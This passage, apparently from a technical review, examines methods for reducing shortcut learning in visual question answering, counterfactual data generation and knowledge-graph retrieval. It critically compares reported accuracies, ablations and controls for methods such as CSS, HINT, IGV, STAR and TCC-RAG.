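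Both of DCCE's branches deal with language. Vosoughi, Deng and colleagues (2023) argue in *Unveiling Cross Modality Bias in Visual Question Answering* that removing the language prior can strengthen shortcuts through the image. In their example, a photograph shows a woman and a cat, the question is "Is she eating?", and CF-VQA confidently answers "cat".

The sum function can produce this kind of error by itself. Suppose the question-only branch gives "cat" a score of −8, because it makes no sense as an answer, and the image-only branch gives it 3. Suppose also that "no" gets 1 from the question-only branch and a total of 2 from the other branches. Before the subtraction, "no" leads by −0.05 to −5.01. Afterwards, with *c* = 0, "cat" leads by 2.99 to 0.26, because the subtraction has removed the context that ruled it out.

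Possible Worlds VQA (PW-VQA), the method that Vosoughi and colleagues propose, uses a different fusion function:

*h* = log [*m*^α × (σ(*z_q*)σ(*z_v*) + σ(*z_q*)σ(*z_k*) + σ(*z_v*)σ(*z_k*))] / (α + 1)

where *m* is the same product as in the harmonic function. They chose α = 1.5 after trying 11 values between 1 and 2. Their derivation blocks only the combined knowledge:

*h*(*z_q*, *z_v*, *z_k*) − *h*(*z_q*, *z_v*, *c*)

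This removes what the question and the image each predict alone. However, the paper's formula for answering questions also replaces the image score with *c*, as CF-VQA does, which would leave the image's direct effect in place. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so it's unclear which version produced the results.

With S-MRL, PW-VQA scored 60.26% on VQA-CP and 61.25% on VQA v2. Its VQA-CP accuracy was higher than that of CF-VQA's sum version on number questions (59.13% versus 21.50%), lower on yes/no questions (88.09% versus 90.61%) and almost the same on "other" questions (45.99%).

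PW-VQA's number score on VQA-CP probably doesn't come from better counting, although Vosoughi and colleagues present it as progress on an open problem. On number questions in VQA v2, PW-VQA scored 43.17%, below the plain model's 45.95%. Song and colleagues report that always answering "1" to "how many" questions is right about 60% of the time on the shifted VQA-CP data. Number questions and "how many" questions are not quite the same set, but a model could reach PW-VQA's score on VQA-CP by preferring "1", without counting.

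These scores also can't show that PW-VQA reduces image shortcuts, because VQA-CP changes only how answers relate to question types. A test for image shortcuts would have to change how answers relate to objects, as two of the sets in VQA-VS do. Even perfectly subtracting the separate effects of the question and the image would miss many shortcuts, because most of the rules that Dancette and colleagues found combine words with objects. One such rule predicts "tennis" from "what sport" and a racket. A model can learn this kind of rule in its combined branch, which CF-VQA and PW-VQA both treat as the legitimate route to the answer.

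## Training on counterfactual examples and marked evidence

A developer can add training items for which a shortcut gives the wrong answer, instead of subtracting the shortcut. For VQA v2, the search for such items among similar photographs did not always succeed. Most later methods instead edit existing items to make counterfactual examples, which are items changed in one respect and given the answer that the change requires.

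### How to label an edited item

In image recognition, the edit usually determines the new label. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Causal Logit Perturbation* (2025) removes the object from some images, which changes the label, and the background from others, which doesn't. For example, the network trains on images of grass that aren't labeled "cow" and images of cows without grass.

In VQA, the label also depends on the question. Erasing a man's tie changes the answer to "What color is the man's tie?" but not to "Is the man smiling?". Even when an edit changes the answer, the new answer may be unknown. Once the tie is erased, we know only that the answer is no longer "green". The CV-VQA edits avoid this problem by removing one of several counted objects, so the answer falls by one. Several methods instead give every candidate answer a target of zero, which is possible because many VQA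 models score each candidate separately.

### Masking the objects and words that matter most

The best-known method of this kind is Counterfactual Samples Synthesizing (CSS), which Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Samples Synthesizing for Robust Visual Question Answering*, designed to need no human annotation. For each training item, it edits either the image or the question, with equal probability. An image edit has five steps:

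1. Take the nouns from the question and answer, and select the detected objects whose names are closest to them in meaning.
2. Estimate how much each selected object contributes to the correct answer, by summing the gradient of that answer's probability over the object's features.
3. Turn the contributions into shares with softmax, and take the largest until they add up to more than 0.65. These are the critical objects.
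4. Remove the critical objects to make the edited image.
5. Show the model only the critical objects, with the original question. If a correct answer is among its top predictions, delete that answer from the edited image's label.

Suppose a tie, a shirt and a face have contributions of 2, 1 and 0. Their shares are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so CSS removes only the tie. If the model can answer "green" from the tie alone, the edited image gets the label "not green". To edit a question, CSS keeps the words that give the question type, such as "what color", and masks the remaining word with the largest contribution.

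The table shows accuracy in percent on VQA-CP, with the baselines as Chen and colleagues reran them.

| | All | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 39.68 | 41.93 | 12.68 | 45.91 |
| UpDn with CSS | 41.16 | 43.96 | 12.78 | 47.48 |
| Bias product | 39.86 | 41.96 | 12.59 | 46.25 |
| Bias product with CSS | 48.32 | 70.44 | 13.84 | 46.20 |
| Learned-Mixin with penalty | 52.45 | 69.81 | 44.46 | 45.54 |
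| Learned-Mixin with penalty and CSS | 58.95 | 84.37 | 49.42 | 48.21 |

About two thirds of the 6.5 points that CSS added to Learned-Mixin come from yes/no questions, where the final score is close to the 83.25% that inverted guessing gets without an image. On VQA v2, the same combination lowered accuracy from 61.64% to 59.91%, and yes/no accuracy fell by 4.6 points. This drop partly explains the small remaining gap between the two datasets, 0.96 points, which Chen and colleagues present as evidence of reduced bias.

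The scores for "other" questions are more encouraging. With Learned-Mixin, they rose by 2.7 points on VQA-CP and stayed at about 55% on VQA v2. Plain UpDn gained only 1.5 points overall, but most of that gain came from "other" questions, which a model can't answer by inverting its prior.

For each question, Chen and colleagues also identified the object that most influenced the model's answer and measured how similar its name was to the nouns in the question and answer. CSS raised the average similarity from 29.67% to 33.43%. This is a weak test because CSS uses the same similarity to select candidate objects for masking.

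The automatic labels can be wrong. If the model can't answer from the critical objects, the edited image keeps its original label. That is correct if CSS picked the wrong objects, but if the model is not good enough yet, it learns to answer "green" without seeing the tie. A later version, *Counterfactual Samples Synthesizing and Training for Robust Visual Question Answering* (2021), assigns soft answers instead. CSS can also mislabel questions about absent objects. If the answer to "Is there a clock?" is "no", it remains "no" whatever CSS removes from the image, but CSS can still remove "no" as the correct answer.

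### Mixing two items until the answer changes

Abbasnejad, Teney and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Vision and Language Learning*, avoid the labelling problem by never training on the edited item directly. They mix the features *v* of a photograph with the features *v′* of another one, chosen at random:

*ṽ* = *u* × *v* + (1 − *u*) × *v′*

They do the same with questions. An optimiser looks for the largest *u*, and so the smallest change, that makes the original answer unlikely. The loss on the original item is then multiplied by

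*P*(answer | original item) / *P*(answer | mixed item)

up to a fixed maximum. If the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 before mixing and 0.2 after, the item counts three times as much as usual. If the model answers from the wording alone, mixing in another photograph hardly changes the probability, and the weight stays near 1.

On VQA-CP, the method raised UpDn's accuracy from 39.74% to 42.12%, and its score on "other" questions from 46.05% to 48.34%. On VQA v2, it raised the accuracy of Pythia, a stronger model, from 68.49% to 68.77%. These gains are small, but the method didn't improve accuracy on one dataset by lowering it on the other.

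The gain was larger with less training data. With a tenth of the VQA-CP training set, accuracy on "other" questions rose from 25.4% to 33.8%. We would also expect this if mixing worked as ordinary data augmentation, like Mixup. Abbasnejad and colleagues tested part of this explanation on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. A ResNet18 scored 75.61% without mixing, 76.5% with values of *u* sampled from a learned distribution, and 77.75% with optimised values. Searching for the smallest change therefore seems to help, but CIFAR-100 doesn't test for shortcuts, and the VQA experiments don't include this comparison.

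### Learning from the difference between paired items

Ordinary training shuffles the edited items in with the rest, which discards the information about which two belong together. Teney, Abbasnedjad and van den Hengel (2020), in *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision*, add a loss that uses it. Let *xᵢ* and *xⱼ* be the features of a pair with different answers, and *g* the gradient of the model's score at *xᵢ*, which is the direction in which the score changes fastest. The loss is

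1 − cos(*g*, *xⱼ* − *xᵢ*)

The loss is zero if the score changes fastest in the direction from one item to the other. Suppose an image has two features, one for the animal and one for the background, and a pair of images differs only in the animal, so the difference is (1, 0). A model with gradient (1, 3) responds mostly to the background and has a loss of 0.68, while a model with gradient (3, 1) responds mostly to the animal and has a loss of 0.05.

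Their clearest results come from a task in which a network lists all the objects in a photograph. Agarwal and colleagues made the edited photographs by erasing objects. "Unseen combinations" are edited photographs whose set of objects never occurs in training. Scores are mean average precision in percent.

| | Original | Edited | Unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training images only | 71.8 | 58.1 | 54.8 |
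| With edited images | 72.1 | 64.0 | 56.0 |
| With edited images and gradient loss | 72.9 | 65.2 | 57.7 |
| With gradient loss on random pairs | 71.8 | 63.9 | 56.1 |

The last row reports a kind of control that most papers on causal attention lack. The gradient loss helped only when it used real counterfactual pairs, so an arbitrary constraint on the gradient can't explain the gain. On the edited photographs, though, most of the improvement came from adding edited images to the training set, which added 5.9 points, while the gradient loss added 1.2.

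For VQA-CP, Teney and colleagues used maps of the regions people had looked at to answer a question, which exist for about 7% of the training questions. They masked these regions and set the target score for every answer to zero. Adding the edited examples to Unshuffling raised accuracy from 42.39% to 46.0%, and the gradient loss raised it to 46.8%. The whole gain came from yes/no questions, while accuracy on "other" questions fell from 47.24% to 45.9%. Teney and colleagues warn that a model giving a constant answer can score above 62% on yes/no questions.

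When they trained UpDn on "other" questions alone, the edited items raised accuracy from 43.3% to 45.0% on the shifted test and from 54.7% to 55.9% on in-distribution questions. This is a better result than that of the random-image regulariser, which had gained about two points on "other" questions but lost two in-distribution points. Adding the gradient loss changed the two scores to 44.7% and 56.1%, so the edited items accounted for nearly all the improvement on VQA.

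### Swapping the rest of a video

Videos are easier to recombine than photographs because a developer can swap whole clips. *Invariant Grounding for Video Question Answering* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a man jumping beside a running track. Most training videos showing a track have the answer "race", so a model answers "race" here too.

Their method, IGV, divides each video into 16 clips. A small network reads the question and assigns each clip either to the scene that supports the answer or to the rest. The method then replaces the rest with clips from other training videos, so that the jump might follow shots of clouds or the sea. Training minimises three losses:

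- The error of the answer from the supporting scene alone.
- The distance between the answer from the rest alone and a uniform guess over all candidates.
- The distance between the answer from the recombined video and the answer from the supporting scene alone.

The swapped clips, unlike the dictionary in CATT, give the network actual combinations of evidence and context that the dataset lacks. The table shows accuracy in percent with the researchers' own base model.

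| | MSVD-QA | MSRVTT-QA |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 36.1 | 36.3 |
| Supporting scene only | 36.0 | 36.7 |
| With the uniform-guess loss | 37.4 | 37.8 |
| With the swapping loss | 38.2 | 37.4 |
| With both | 40.8 | 38.3 |

Selecting clips had almost no effect without the other losses to guide it. IGV also improved two older models, by 3.1 and 3.4 points on MSVD-QA and by 2.0 and 1.4 on MSRVTT-QA. Li and colleagues attribute the larger gains on MSVD-QA to more severe shortcuts in that dataset. But MSVD-QA also has about a fifth as many questions as MSRVTT-QA, and swapping clips is a form of data augmentation, which tends to help more when data are scarce. A version that chose the supporting clips at random would separate the two explanations, but the ablation doesn't include one, and both tests are in-distribution.

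The supporting clips are unlabeled, so the network can also learn to select the wrong ones. *What You Ask is What You Ground* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that models that select part of a video before answering often choose nearly the same part for different questions. IGV's designers also say that the swapped clips might introduce new shortcuts.

### Training on the regions that people marked

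If selecting the relevant image regions is the weak point, people can do it. For one VQA dataset, annotators sharpened parts of a blurred photograph until they could answer the question, which showed the regions they needed. *Taking a HINT* (Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues, 2019) used maps of these regions, available for about 6% of the data.

Training UpDn's attention weights to match the maps left its accuracy on VQA-CP nearly unchanged, at 39.37% compared with 39.49% without this training, because the later layers don't have to use what the attention selects. HINT instead compares the maps with gradients, which depend on the whole network. It calculates a region's importance by summing the gradient of the correct answer's score over the region's features. For each pair of regions that the network ranks in the opposite order to people, HINT adds the difference in importance to the loss. If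 people rank the bananas above the fruit stand but the network gives them importances of 0.2 and 0.5, that pair adds 0.3.

HINT raised overall accuracy on VQA-CP to 46.73%. Accuracy rose from 45.21% to 67.27% on yes/no questions and from 42.98% to 45.88% on "other" questions. On VQA v2, overall accuracy rose slightly, from 62.85% to 63.38%. The rank correlation between the network's importances and the human maps rose from −0.09 to 0.18, which is still low.

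Wu and Mooney (2019), in *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering*, noticed that a model can use the right region and still give the wrong answer. Asked what a man is eating, UpDn relied on the banana but answered "hot dog", the more common answer in training. Their method, SCR, starts from six probably relevant objects and strengthens the influence of the most important one on the correct answer. It then takes up to five wrong answers that score higher than the correct one, and penalises the model if they depend on this object more than the correct answer does.

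SCR scored 49.5% on VQA-CP when the relevant objects came from people's written explanations and 49.1% when they came from the human maps. It scored 48.5% when they came only from the nouns in the question and answer, so the human evidence added at most one percentage point.

### The negative case analysis

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (also known as *Visual Grounding Methods for VQA are Working for the Wrong Reasons!*), tested whether marked evidence helped. The study's HINT results appeared earlier as an example of a noise control. The full comparison is of both methods trained with the regions people had marked, the reverse of those markings, and random importance scores. The table gives VQA-CP accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs. Plain UpDn scored 40.1%.

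| | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant regions | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| Irrelevant regions | 48.0 | 49.2 |
| Random regions, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Random regions, new in every epoch | 48.1 | 49.2 |

The differences between versions of a method were not statistically significant. The versions also tended to get the same questions right. HINT trained on relevant regions agreed with its other versions on about 90% to 92% of the test questions, and with plain UpDn on 84%.

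Training on the relevant regions made the models use those regions a little more, but this made no difference to their accuracy. With HINT, the region with the most influence on a correct answer was among the three that people considered most relevant in 29.8% of cases, and with SCR in 19.8%. Both shares were higher than after training on irrelevant or random regions.

Shrestha and colleagues attributed the gain to regularisation, which made the models rely less on the usual training answers. To test this, they dropped the regions and added a penalty that pushes every answer's score towards zero, even when the model's prediction is correct. The penalty raised UpDn's accuracy to 48.9% when applied to a fixed 1% of the training data and to 48.2% when applied to all of it.

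It is odd that this penalty works, because a network that minimised the combined loss exactly on all the data would halve every answer's probability without changing the ranking. The gain probably depends on how training proceeds and when it stops, which is another reason to distrust small differences on VQA-CP.

HINT and SCR also did worse than UpDn on VQA v2 when the researchers fine-tuned them only on the questions with marked regions, as they had for VQA-CP. Both methods reached 61.3% accuracy, compared with 64.4% for UpDn. Selvaraju and colleagues had reported a small gain, but they had also trained on questions without marked regions, using the ordinary loss.

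Marked evidence may still be useful despite this result. *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (Reich and Schultz, 2024) points out that the features of a marked region often lack the information needed to answer the question, for example because the detector misread the object. Rewarding a model for using such a region teaches it little. In the paper's experiments, methods that train on marked evidence worked much better when the relevant information was present. This supports trying them again with better vision models, but the published gains still can't be credited to marked evidence, because random regions reproduced them.

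The analysis also raises a doubt about how much the choice of masked objects matters in CSS, which gives many edited items a target of zero for every answer. The CSS ablations vary the number of masked objects and words but don't mask random ones. However, plain UpDn gained only 1.5 points from CSS, so the zero labels don't have the same effect as the penalty. Masking random objects while keeping the labels would be a simple way to measure how much the choice matters.

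### Unnatural edits and new cues

An edited image can have the right label but look like nothing a camera would produce. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that a network's behaviour on such inputs is hard to predict, and what it learns from them may not carry over to real images. The clearest example comes from text, where Teney and colleagues trained a model to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Adding training sentences that people had edited to change the correct label lowered accuracy on a different dataset from 46.0% to 42.4%. They suspect that the edited sentences were too unnatural. With the gradient loss, accuracy recovered to 46.8%, so the pairs of original and edited sentences still contained useful information.

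Image generators make more natural edits but may add new cues. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) reports that an earlier method for making young faces look old put dark patches on some women's chins, because older men in the data often had beards. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) explains that text-guided editing models rely on correlations in their training data, so even a minor edit can change something else in the image.

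Unusual images are also hard to generate. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) used an image model to generate subjects such as animals with an unusual number of legs, and had to reject some of the results. Some of the rejected images were just ambiguous or of poor quality, but the rejections are also consistent with a generator that favours familiar images. A set of counterfactuals may therefore have the fewest examples where the prior is strongest.

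Two precautions are useful when generating counterfactual images. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) locates the object that should change and accepts an edit only if the pixels change enough inside that area and very little outside it. The study of unusual animals also passes the ordinary photographs through the generator, without changing their content. Both groups of images then have the same artefacts from the generator, so a model can't recognise the counterfactuals by their texture.

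### Shortcuts that the edits leave alone

Even a perfect edit breaks only the correlations that involve the features it changes. In the earlier example with the animals and the fence, adding a copy of each image with the background switched would leave the fence as predictive as before.

Generated images can work well against the specific correlation they target. *PRISM* (2025) removed medical devices from chest X-rays, but a classifier still detected them, probably because devices and lung disease occur together in the data. After training on such edits, the classifier correctly classified the devices as absent. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) used edits to reduce a classifier's reliance on the direction the X-ray was taken from. The researchers tested the classifier on images from a different generator, so it couldn't do well just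 because it was familiar with the first generator's edits. *To do(x) or not to do(x)* rebalanced data in which a patient's sex predicted disease, and the classifier improved at every level of bias, even though the generators had learned from the same biased data.

There are few measurements of shortcuts that the edits don't address. The closest come from *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (Sun, Ji and colleagues, 2026), a study of multimodal language models. One model plans an edit that should change the answer, an image editor carries it out, and another model checks that the answer has changed and the rest of the scene has not. About 87% of the edits succeed. The study used 2,365 pairs for training and 594 for testing.

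They use distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce a teacher's probabilities for each next word. Here the teacher is a slowly updated copy of the student that also receives a hint about the answer. The student has to match the teacher on both images and also match how the teacher's probabilities change between them. For each word, this last comparison uses

log *P*(word | original image) − log *P*(word | edited image)

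If the wording of a question adds the same amount to the score of "yellow" for both images, subtracting one score from the other cancels that amount. The student therefore doesn't learn that part of the teacher's language prior from this loss.

| | Pair accuracy | Average of seven other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B before training | 47.64 | 77.29 |
| Self-distillation without pairs | 60.61 | 79.81 |
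| Self-distillation with pairs | 65.82 | 80.97 |

The model also improved on the seven other benchmarks, so training on the pairs didn't make it worse elsewhere, but the pairs and their loss added only 1.2 points over ordinary self-distillation. They account for 5.2 of the 18.2 points gained in pair accuracy, which measures whether the model answers consistently across the two images. Some of this gain may come from familiarity with the editing procedure, which produced both the training and test pairs. The seven benchmarks test perception, general knowledge and hallucination, and a higher average on them can't show whether any particular shortcut became weaker.

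A more direct test would edit only one of two known cues in the training data and measure the model's reliance on both before and after.

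## Shortcuts and causal filters in knowledge-graph question answering

In knowledge-graph question answering, the evidence for an answer is a reasoning path, the chain of relations that leads from an entity in the question to the answer. Training data usually include only the question and the answer, so developers have to guess which path a model should learn. Most VQA datasets similarly do not mark the relevant part of a photograph.

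### How an answer label can teach the wrong path

In many current systems, a retriever searches the graph for paths that seem to fit the question, and a large language model writes the answer from those paths. According to *STAR*, developers often train the retriever using the shortest path from the question's entity to the labelled answer as a good example, and random walks through the graph as bad ones. This is a form of weak supervision, because the labels identify the correct answer but not a sound path to it.

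One of the paper's examples is the question "What country does David Luiz play for?" The intended path goes from the footballer to his team and then to the team's country. But a retriever that compares wording matches "country" with the relation "nationality" and stops there.

Suppose a training set has 100 questions like this one, and 80 of the players belong to teams in their own country. For those 80, the nationality path reaches the labelled answer in one step fewer than the team path. A search for the shortest path therefore marks nationality as correct 80 times and the team path only 20 times, although the team path is right for all 100 players. In the earlier example with animals and backgrounds, every label was right and the network found an easier way to predict it, but here most of the training examples label the shortcut itself as the correct path. A test that checks only the final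 answer would not reveal the problem, since a retriever that always used nationality would score 80%.

The David Luiz question is also ambiguous. The paper takes "play for" to mean playing for a club, but many people would think of a national team. David Luiz is Brazilian and has played for Brazil, so on that reading the nationality path gives the right answer for the wrong reason.

### How often similar and rare paths go wrong

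*STAR* looked for two signs of shortcuts in the paths chosen by existing retrievers. One was very high surface similarity, a score above 0.95 when a language model compares the wording of the path with that of the question. The other was rarity, which meant being among the least frequent 20% of paths in the training set. RoG uses a fine-tuned language model to find paths, while RD-P encodes the question and each path separately and then compares them. WebQSP and GrailQA are sets of questions about Freebase, a large general knowledge graph. The table gives percentages.

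| | Share of wrong choices | Share of right choices |
|---|---|---|
| Very similar wording, RoG on WebQSP | 58.0 | 26.0 |
| Very similar wording, RD-P on GrailQA | 66.8 | 59.6 |
| Rare path, RD-P on WebQSP | 55.5 | 17.9 |
| Rare path, RoG on GrailQA | 90.0 | 65.4 |

RoG's top result on WebQSP is right for 87.1% of the questions. Combined with the first row, this means RoG is wrong about 25% of the time when it chooses a path with very similar wording and about 8% of the time otherwise. RD-P is right for 88.1%, so it fails on about 30% of the questions with rare paths and 7% of the others. Similar wording makes an error more likely, but about three in four such choices are still correct, so a retriever that simply avoided similar wording would do worse.

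The figures are correlations, so they don't show that similarity or rarity caused the errors. Rare paths may also be longer, or involve relations that are hard to understand. Questions with very similar paths may often have several plausible relations to choose from. A more direct test would rename a relation in the graph without changing its meaning, for example from "nationality" to "citizen of", and check whether the retriever still chose it. If the retriever's choice often changed, the wording must have influenced it.

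### Training a retriever on near misses

*STAR* proposes a retriever with three changes. The first is to feed the question and the path to the encoder as one text, so that it can relate their individual words to each other. In the paper's example, "What town was Martin Luther King assassinated in?", RD-P selects the place of burial and answers Atlanta. The new retriever scores the place of death at 0.97 and the place of burial at 0.61, so it correctly answers Memphis.

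The second change is to train on harder examples. The method finds all shortest paths to the labelled answer and keeps those whose wording is at least as similar to the question as the average. To make bad examples, it replaces one relation at a time in a good path, either with one of the 15 most similar relations or with one of 15 random ones. For example, replacing "place of death" with "place of burial" gives a similar but wrong path, a counterfactual example that the retriever must learn to score lower.

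This procedure still depends on weak supervision. In the example with the 100 footballers, it would discard the team path for the 80 players whose nationality gives the right answer, because the team path is not the shortest. If several paths are equally short, the similarity rule favours those most like the question, which is the preference the method is supposed to correct. A replacement can also produce another valid path, which the procedure would label as wrong.

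The third change is to give each path a weight *w* between 0.5 and 3, with higher weights for rarer paths. For a good path with score *s*, the loss is

−log [*w* exp(*s*) / (*w* exp(*s*) + Σⱼ *wⱼ* exp(*sⱼ*))]

where the sum covers the bad paths. The stated aim is to make training concentrate on rare paths, but the printed formula has the opposite effect. Suppose that a good path and a single bad path have the same score, and that the bad path has a weight of 1. If the good path is common and has a weight of 0.5, the loss is 1.10 and the pull towards a higher score is 0.67. If it is rare and has a weight of 3, the loss is only 0.29 and the pull 0.25. Multiplying the whole loss by *w* would do what the designers intended, and their code may do that.

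The next table shows how each change affected the percentage of wrong choices. "Similar" includes only the wrong choices with very similar wording. CWQ is a set of more complex questions derived from WebQSP.

| | WebQSP, all | WebQSP, similar | CWQ, all | CWQ, similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and path read separately | 14.8 | 6.8 | 24.0 | 15.3 |
| Read together | 12.6 | 4.6 | 14.8 | 7.0 |
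| Read together, harder examples | 12.2 | 3.8 | 14.3 | 5.9 |
| Read together, weights | 11.9 | 4.0 | 14.0 | 6.2 |
| All three changes | 11.3 | 3.7 | 13.7 | 5.8 |

Most of the improvement came from reading the question and path together. On CWQ, this lowered the error rate by 9.2 percentage points, 8.3 of which came from errors with very similar wording. That fits the explanation that the old retriever relied on surface similarity. The pattern was less clear with another language model as the encoder. On WebQSP, joint reading reduced that model's errors from 16.4% to 12.4%, but its errors with very similar wording fell only from 4.9% to 4.5%. Joint reading therefore seems to improve the retriever in general, and not only by making it less dependent on this shortcut.

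The harder examples had a smaller effect, lowering the error rate by 0.4 to 1.2 points with each of three encoders on both datasets. Errors with similar wording also fell every time. Because the good and bad examples changed together, the comparison doesn't show how much the near misses contributed. With the weights, errors on rare paths fell by 0.9 points on WebQSP (to 5.8%) and by 0.6 points on CWQ (to 3.2%), which is surprising if the code follows the printed formula.

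The full method also did better than earlier systems. The figures below are the percentages of questions for which the top result was correct. In Graph CoT, a language model explores the graph step by step.

| | WebQSP | CWQ | GrailQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 without a graph | 62.5 | 39.5 | 26.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B without a graph | 75.2 | 55.3 | 41.9 |
| Graph CoT | 85.3 | 66.1 | 78.3 |
| RoG | 87.1 | 83.3 | 73.1 |
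| RD-P | 88.1 | 83.8 | 71.3 |
| *STAR* | 88.7 | 86.3 | 80.4 |

The lead over the next best system is 2.5 points on CWQ and 2.1 on GrailQA. On WebQSP, it is only 0.6 points, or about ten of the 1,628 test questions.

### What different causal filters remove

Developers can also try to remove spurious relations, paths or facts before they influence the answer. CF-KGQA, a causal filter model from 2022, does this in two parts. The first discards relations that are inconsistent with their cluster and builds a pairwise matrix from the rest. The second learns latent factors, a few hidden variables that summarise the patterns in the matrix, and is meant to separate them from the confounder.

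This design addresses a real problem, but each part relies on an assumption that the data can't confirm. A relation can be unusual for its cluster and still be the right one for a question, so the first part could increase errors on rare paths. The second part can only detect a confounder that affects the matrix. Even then, two relations may occur together because of a confounder or because many questions require both, as with a player's team and the team's country. Both explanations can produce the same data, as with the hidden scene types discussed earlier. A useful control would be to discard the same number of relations at random and see how much of any improvement remains.

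Zhang and Zhang (2023) apply a similar idea to a different task in *CausE*, predicting missing triples in a knowledge graph. They learn separate representations for confounders and train the model to make predictions that are stable despite them. They report better predictions than earlier methods, but this task has no question whose wording could mislead the model, so the result is weak evidence that separating out a confounder would help a retriever choose the right path.

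Elsewhere, "causal filter" can mean quite different things.

| Filter | What it removes | Basis for the decision |
|---|---|---|
| CF-KGQA | Inconsistent relations and the influence of a confounder | Patterns in the data |
| Cause-and-effect filter | Relations that do not state a cause and its effect | The meaning of the relation |
| CausalRAG2 | Facts that seem unimportant for the question | A language model's judgement |
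| TCC-RAG | Repeated facts and facts from the wrong period | Fixed rules |

Whether a relation describes a cause is separate from whether its link to the answer is spurious. Keeping only relations that state a cause and its effect makes sense for some medical questions, such as which drug could have produced a symptom. But this filter would remove the correct path for David Luiz, because the relation between a player and a team is not causal. It can also keep a true causal statement that is irrelevant to the question.

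CausalRAG2 (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) builds its graph from documents. A language model extracts entities and relations, and an algorithm groups them into modules. The language model then reads the modules' summaries in pairs and links two modules with a "causal gate" if a causal connection between them seems plausible. To answer a question, the system collects facts from several modules, and the language model selects which to keep. Wang and colleagues use "causal" to mean logical dependencies and sequences of events described in the text, rather than causes inferred from data.

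The filtering prompt has the model list the items most important to the question and those least important, which the prompt labels spurious. But an unimportant fact isn't necessarily spurious, and a language model that associates "country" with nationality could easily list the spurious nationality fact as important. The filter therefore works mainly as a relevance check, and its quality depends on the same kind of model whose shortcuts it is supposed to correct.

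Wang and colleagues tested the gates more thoroughly than the filter. On 500 questions about computer science papers, they compared causal gates with the same number of random gates and with gates between modules with similar summaries. F1, which measures word overlap between the generated and correct answers, was 31.62% with causal gates, 23.86% with random ones and 24.87% with similarity-based ones. Two experts also judged 191 of 200 causal gates valid.

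Random gates are a useful noise control, but they may be harmful. An evaluator model gave the answers produced with them a relevance score of 46.65%, while answers written without any retrieved evidence scored 48.79% in the main experiment on the same subject. A fairer comparison is with no gates at all. In the ablation, adding gates without the filter improved the retrieval of relevant text but made the answers worse, and all the measures improved only when the filter was added too. The filter therefore seems to remove distracting material, but there is no matching control in which it removes facts at random or keeps only the most relevant ones.

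To check the filter's stability, Wang and colleagues ran it three times on the same questions and measured the overlap between the sets of facts it selected, where 1 means identical sets. The average overlap was 0.85 for GPT-oss-120B, 0.96 for Qwen3-4B and 0.53 for Llama-3.2-3B. They conclude that larger models make more stable decisions, but the most stable of the three, Qwen3-4B, has only 4 billion parameters. Stability also doesn't show that the decisions are right, since a model that made the same mistakes every time would score 1.

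*CARA* (2026) also uses a language model to judge whether a piece of evidence is consequential and essential for the answer. It examines fewer graph nodes than other retrieval agents, but these judgements make it slower to answer. The paper acknowledges that the judgements are not formal causal inference.

### Rules for questions about time

*TCC-RAG* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed rules to answer questions about dated facts, such as "After Mexico, which country did China visit?" The system stores all of China's visits in a list sorted by date, looks up the visit to Mexico and selects the visits that came later. For questions about the first or last of these, it takes the earliest or latest. A system that searches by similarity may return many facts about China and Mexico but miss the visit that answers the question.

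After this search, the filter removes duplicates, drops facts that do not satisfy "before", "after" or "same", and checks that the remaining facts share the required relation and are in chronological order. Zhang and colleagues say they use "causal" in an operational sense, not an interventional one. The filter does not need a confounder or a causal graph, and anyone can check whether it has applied its rules correctly.

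On MULTITQ, a set of questions about dated events, TCC-RAG answered 84.7% correctly, compared with 76.5% for the best earlier method. Its advantage was largest on questions that combine several conditions, where accuracy rose from 42.4% to 69.1%. The ablation results, in percent, show which parts mattered.

| | All questions | Several conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 84.7 | 69.1 |
| Without the filter | 84.1 | 66.4 |
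| Without the sorted lists and event graph | 64.7 | 12.7 |

Nearly all the improvement came from organising the facts by date, while the filter added 0.6 points overall. The search has already applied the time limits, so the filter usually has little left to remove. The filter may be more useful for the 15.5% of questions for which the search finds nothing and the system falls back on similarity. Accuracy was 49.2% on these questions and 91.2% on the rest. Zhang and colleagues do not report the filter's effect on these questions separately.

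"Causal" can also describe how one step in a system depends on another. *Crake* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) translates a question into a formal database query in three steps: identifying the entities and variables, deciding which ones to connect, and choosing a relation for each connection. The paper describes the second step as causally dependent on the first, and the system passes the first step's predictions to the second. This improves the translation but is not designed to remove spurious correlations, so developers comparing "causal" systems need to check how the term is used in each.

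### Counterfactual questions and front-door prompting

The near misses in *STAR* change the path but not the question. A developer can also change the question. "What country does David Luiz play for?" and "What country is David Luiz a citizen of?" are worded almost the same but require different paths. Training on both could teach a retriever to focus on the words that differ.

These counterfactual questions are easier to label than edited photographs. CSS can often establish only that the answer is no longer "green", whereas a database query for the new question returns the new answer. The pair is most useful if the two answers differ. If the player's team is in his own country, both questions have the same answer, and a retriever that always follows the nationality path gets both right. A developer can avoid this by choosing players for whom the two paths lead to different countries, or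 by labeling the paths as well as the answers.

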